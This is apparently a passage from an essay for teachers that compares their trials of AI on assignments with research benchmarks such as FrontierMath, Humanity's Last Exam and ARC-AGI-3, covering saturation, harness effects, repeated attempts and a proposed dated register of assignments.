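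In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The error was far larger for original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

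These forecasts are mostly about mathematics and programming, so they don't show that people were equally wrong about essays or reflections. Forecasters also didn't underestimate everything. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. He thinks his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high.

Some well-known forecasts were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five of its 12 forecasts by August. It judged only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four it judged wrong included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme,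 while Todd's panels mostly gave middle estimates, so both results can be true.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. He wasn't sure a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

His second reason would also explain why a model's first passing grade can surprise a teacher. Suppose a model scores 2% on an exam with a pass mark of 40%, and each new version doubles the score. The next four versions score 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, which are all fails, and the fifth scores 64%. A teacher who records only pass or fail will see no change across those four versions, even though each one improved.

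## Research benchmarks built to defeat models

AI researchers also write questions they hope a model will get wrong, a practice they call adversarial testing. They collect the questions into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and give it to one model after another. Unlike teachers, who want models to keep failing, researchers want to find out when the failures stop.

### Questions written against a live model

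*Adversarial NLI* (2019), a project at the University of North Carolina and Facebook, used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. As a model answered, people tried to write statements it would get wrong. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a new model and set aside a new test set, so the questions grew harder each round.

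Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, sorted the dataset's test questions by hand by the kind of inference each required, and compared models on each kind. Teachers' guides usually name a broad weakness, such as critical thinking, without sorting any failures.

*Dynabench* (2021) turned the method into a web platform for several language tasks. It noted that models once took decades to match people on a benchmark but by then often took only a few years. Its creators hoped that continually collecting new questions would speed up research more than fixed tests did. Both projects predate ChatGPT, so the failures they collected came from models far weaker than the ones students use now.

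For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), experts in many fields submitted difficult questions, and the organisers kept those that the leading models of the time failed. Low scores at launch were therefore partly a result of the selection. The filter also tends to keep questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, five of which have a wrong official answer, and a model gets 90% of the other 95 right. The filter keeps about 9.5 of the good questions and all five bad ones, because a correct answer to a bad question is marked wrong. About a third of the final test is then faulty, compared with 5% of the submissions.

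In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Choosing questions because models failed them may be part of the reason. A teacher who keeps only the questions that ChatGPT "fails" runs the same risk, since teachers' answer keys contain mistakes too, as Landsburg's did.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that in July 2025 the best model solved 6.3% of Tier 4, the hardest part, and most leading models solved none of it. The best score amounts to three of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

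In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 remaining private problems and would leave a better model at most one more to gain. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the model also solved the last problem no AI had solved. It adds that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the test to separate them.

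The questions had changed during those 14 months. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the staff at that time knew of errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and seven removals among the original 50 Tier 4 problems. If each of those 19 errors had made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version. The repairs probably account for part of the rise, but not all of it, because models had already gone from 6.3% to 38% before the repairs.

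Other early failures had technical rather than mathematical causes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025 after connection errors on eight of the 48 problems, and that such errors generally counted as wrong answers. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit on text per problem tenfold because more and more models were reaching it. Readers can discount these failures because Epoch AI logged its changes, which few teaching guides do.

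OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results give no sign that the model benefited from leaked answers.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation across 60 text-only benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best score, *s₁*, and the fifth best, *s₅*, and divided it by the gap's standard error, *SE*, a measure of how much it could vary by chance. Their saturation index is:

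*S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)*

An index near 1 means the test can't distinguish between the top five models. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. It normally shrinks as the number of questions grows, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number in the formula so that a few enormous tests wouldn't dominate. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 88%, their method treats the test as having 20 questions and gives an index of 0.84, which is high. Using all 400 questions gives an index of 0.03, which is low. When they tried the ordinary method on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the benchmarks' order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence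 of how benchmarks compare in saturation than of how many have saturated.

The index can also be high when all five models do badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model can make such a test informative again.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Requiring open answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

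Hidden questions didn't last longer than public ones either, but only four of the study's 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Tier 4, which was expert-written and mostly hidden, lasted 14 months. Secrecy is still useful because it makes a high score easier to trust. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives this as the reason the organisers of another benchmark series report top scores only on unpublished tasks.

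### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the set-up

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in that series, can depend heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to get a model's best performance. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the series, launched the test on 25 March 2026. It contains 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed. Weeks after the launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The blogger ddxgz expressed surprise at these scores in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

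In July OpenAI's staff looked at why GPT-5.6 Sol was also doing badly on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness, the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves, threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and had the system summarise long records instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

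OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger gap when it tested the company's next model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a standard harness, used for every company's models, and for an adapted one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The November scores on the standard harness come from posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and those on the adapted one come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

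| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The test is saturated with the adapted harness, but with the standard harness it still separates the two November models and ranks them in the opposite order.

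GPT-6 Astra's score also depended on how much it reasoned. On the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% across effort settings, and it did better with no reasoning than with a little. On the adapted harness, which preserved the model's private reasoning and condensed long records, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Anyone who had tested only the low setting on the standard harness would have reported a large weakness that almost disappeared on the adapted one.

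ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness tests every model under the same conditions, and the foundation thinks a truly general AI should succeed under them. The adapted harness is closer to what customers get, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT. The adapted score is therefore more relevant to a teacher who wants to know what students can do with ChatGPT.

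Early results suggested that the first scores depended on more than the model. Soon after the launch, custom software from a group at Duke raised Claude's score on a version of one game from 0.25% to 97.1%, according to Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models*. A result from one game with tailor-made software is weak evidence about the other 134. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an openly available model, running offline on one graphics card for nine hours. The agents tested their guesses in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules in files. Frieder credits many small choices in design and training, so better elicitation explains only part of the score.

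With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. The test's designers had also predicted that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than people.

### What teachers do better and worse

| | Teachers' trials and contests | Research benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Assignments that teachers choose to test or submit | Problems that experts choose, often for difficulty |
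| Questions | Often rewritten until the model fails | Fixed, usually with version numbers |
| Scoring | One marker's judgement, sometimes with a rubric | Often an automatic check of the answer |
| Secrecy | Students see the task and may share it | Often partly hidden |
| Retesting | Rare | Routine when a new model appears |
| Realism | Real coursework | Narrower, more artificial tasks |
| Cost | Minutes or hours of a teacher's time | $17,000 to $50,000 for one run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |

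The largest advantage of benchmarks is retesting. ARC Prize gave the same games to each new model, so it could track a weakness from month to month, while most teachers' predictions have been tested only once or not at all.

Neither the benchmarks nor the teachers' assignments are representative samples. Problems that experts pick for their difficulty can't show what share of a mathematician's work AI can do, and contest entries can't show what share of a degree it can do. Published results are also biased. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Teachers' reports tend to have the opposite bias, because teachers rarely report when a tip fails and AI can do the assignment.

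Teachers' assignments are much more varied than these benchmarks. Teachers have tried crochet patterns, unethical clinical trials, arguments in the style of Thrasymachus and a novel paired with five economics papers. FrontierMath requires answers that a program can check, and ARC Prize describes its games as closed-ended and tightly limited in scope. A benchmark made only of such tasks would leave out most of the kinds of work a history student hands in.

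Marking to local standards makes results harder to compare, but it also shows whether a model's work would pass a particular course, which a benchmark score of 70% can't establish. A teacher who wrongly trusts an assignment may also give good grades to cheats, and students who want those grades will put more effort into using a model than a researcher who runs a standard prompt.

### What a failed attempt can prove

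A model that fails to solve a problem in one attempt may solve it in another. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models had one attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, with $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. Every successful attempt at those three cost over $300, so the budget limit alone could have prevented the model from solving them in the official test. Epoch AI sensibly left GPT-6 Astra's official score at 3%, since the other models hadn't had the same extra chances.

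A model can solve different problems on repeated attempts, even with the same budget. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, for a total of eight different problems.

A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that passes 45% of the time will fail five independent attempts in a row with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%. A teacher who sees five failures can reasonably rule out a model that usually passes, but not one that passes 40% of the time. Ruling out a pass rate of 5% or more with the same confidence would take 59 failures in a row.

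A test built from one model's failures understates that model's ability. Suppose ChatGPT and Claude each get 70 of 100 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a teacher keeps only the 30 questions that ChatGPT got wrong, Claude would get about 21 of them right and look far better than ChatGPT, though the two are equally good. Letting ChatGPT try again would correct some of this, as in the earlier example where a model correctly answered 32% of the questions it had just failed, but ChatGPT would still miss the questions it consistently gets wrong. A fair comparison needs questions chosen without looking at either model's answers.

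Anyone who reports a result should also record the model, the tools and the date. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had three accurate ARC-AGI-3 scores: 7.8%, 13.3% and 38.3%. The first came from unpublished games, and the other two came from public games with different harnesses. Even in July, "AI scores 8% on puzzle games" would have been a poor summary because it left out these conditions, and by September it would have been useless.

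A retest should repeat the old conditions as well as try the new ones. ARC Prize's standard harness shows that the models themselves improved between spring and September, and the adapted harness shows what the memory features added. The adapted score of 99.9% alone could not have separated these two effects.

The same comparison helps distinguish a lack of access from a lack of ability. When the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, the model lost information it had just worked out. OpenAI's staff identified this as an access problem by restoring the information without changing the model.

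### A dated register of assignments

Teachers could make their trials much more useful by recording them in a shared register. Each entry would contain one version of an assignment, one prediction about it and every result. The table shows an invented entry for Macmillan Learning's question about a low laboratory yield and an equipment fault.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Explain a yield 15% below the expected one; version 1, with marking guide |
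| Prediction | Most answers will score below the pass mark of 50%; the teacher is 70% sure; 1 February 2027 |
| Expected obstacle | Access: the model doesn't know about the fault |
| Model and tools | Exact model and version, reasoning setting, web search on |
| Material supplied | Run A: the question alone. Run B: the question and one sentence about the fault |
| Effort | Five new chats per run, with one follow-up prompt in each |
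| Marking | Ten AI answers among 20 student answers; markers don't know which are which |
| Results | All ten marks, including passes |
| Next test | August 2027, with the same runs on a current model |

Comparing the two runs, as in the test of the balloon essay, distinguishes what the model had access to from what it could do. If the answers pass in run A, the model didn't need the fault to pass, and the teacher may want to review the marking guide.

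The teacher should enter the prediction before running any test. If teachers also said how sure they were, their entries would provide a record of how well they forecast AI marks on particular tasks, which the research on folk models lacks.

Each participating course should also add a few ordinary assignments that somebody draws at random, to provide the comparison that the contests lacked.

Some assignments would have to stay private, or later models might learn the answers from the register. For the public ones, a teacher could write a second version with the same structure and different details, and use both in each retest. A model that passes only the published version may have memorised it. Students would have to consent to the use of their answers, with their names removed, and testers would have to switch off any setting that lets a company train on what they upload.

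Marking would take the most time. A register of 100 assignments, each run twice with five attempts per run, would produce 1,000 AI answers per model. At ten minutes each, marking them would take about 167 hours, not counting the student answers. A single department could start with 20 assignments, which would take about 33 hours. Five attempts provide little evidence about any one assignment, but combining the results of several assignments that rest on the same predicted weakness would provide more.

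A prediction that fails should stay in the register with the date and the model that overturned it.
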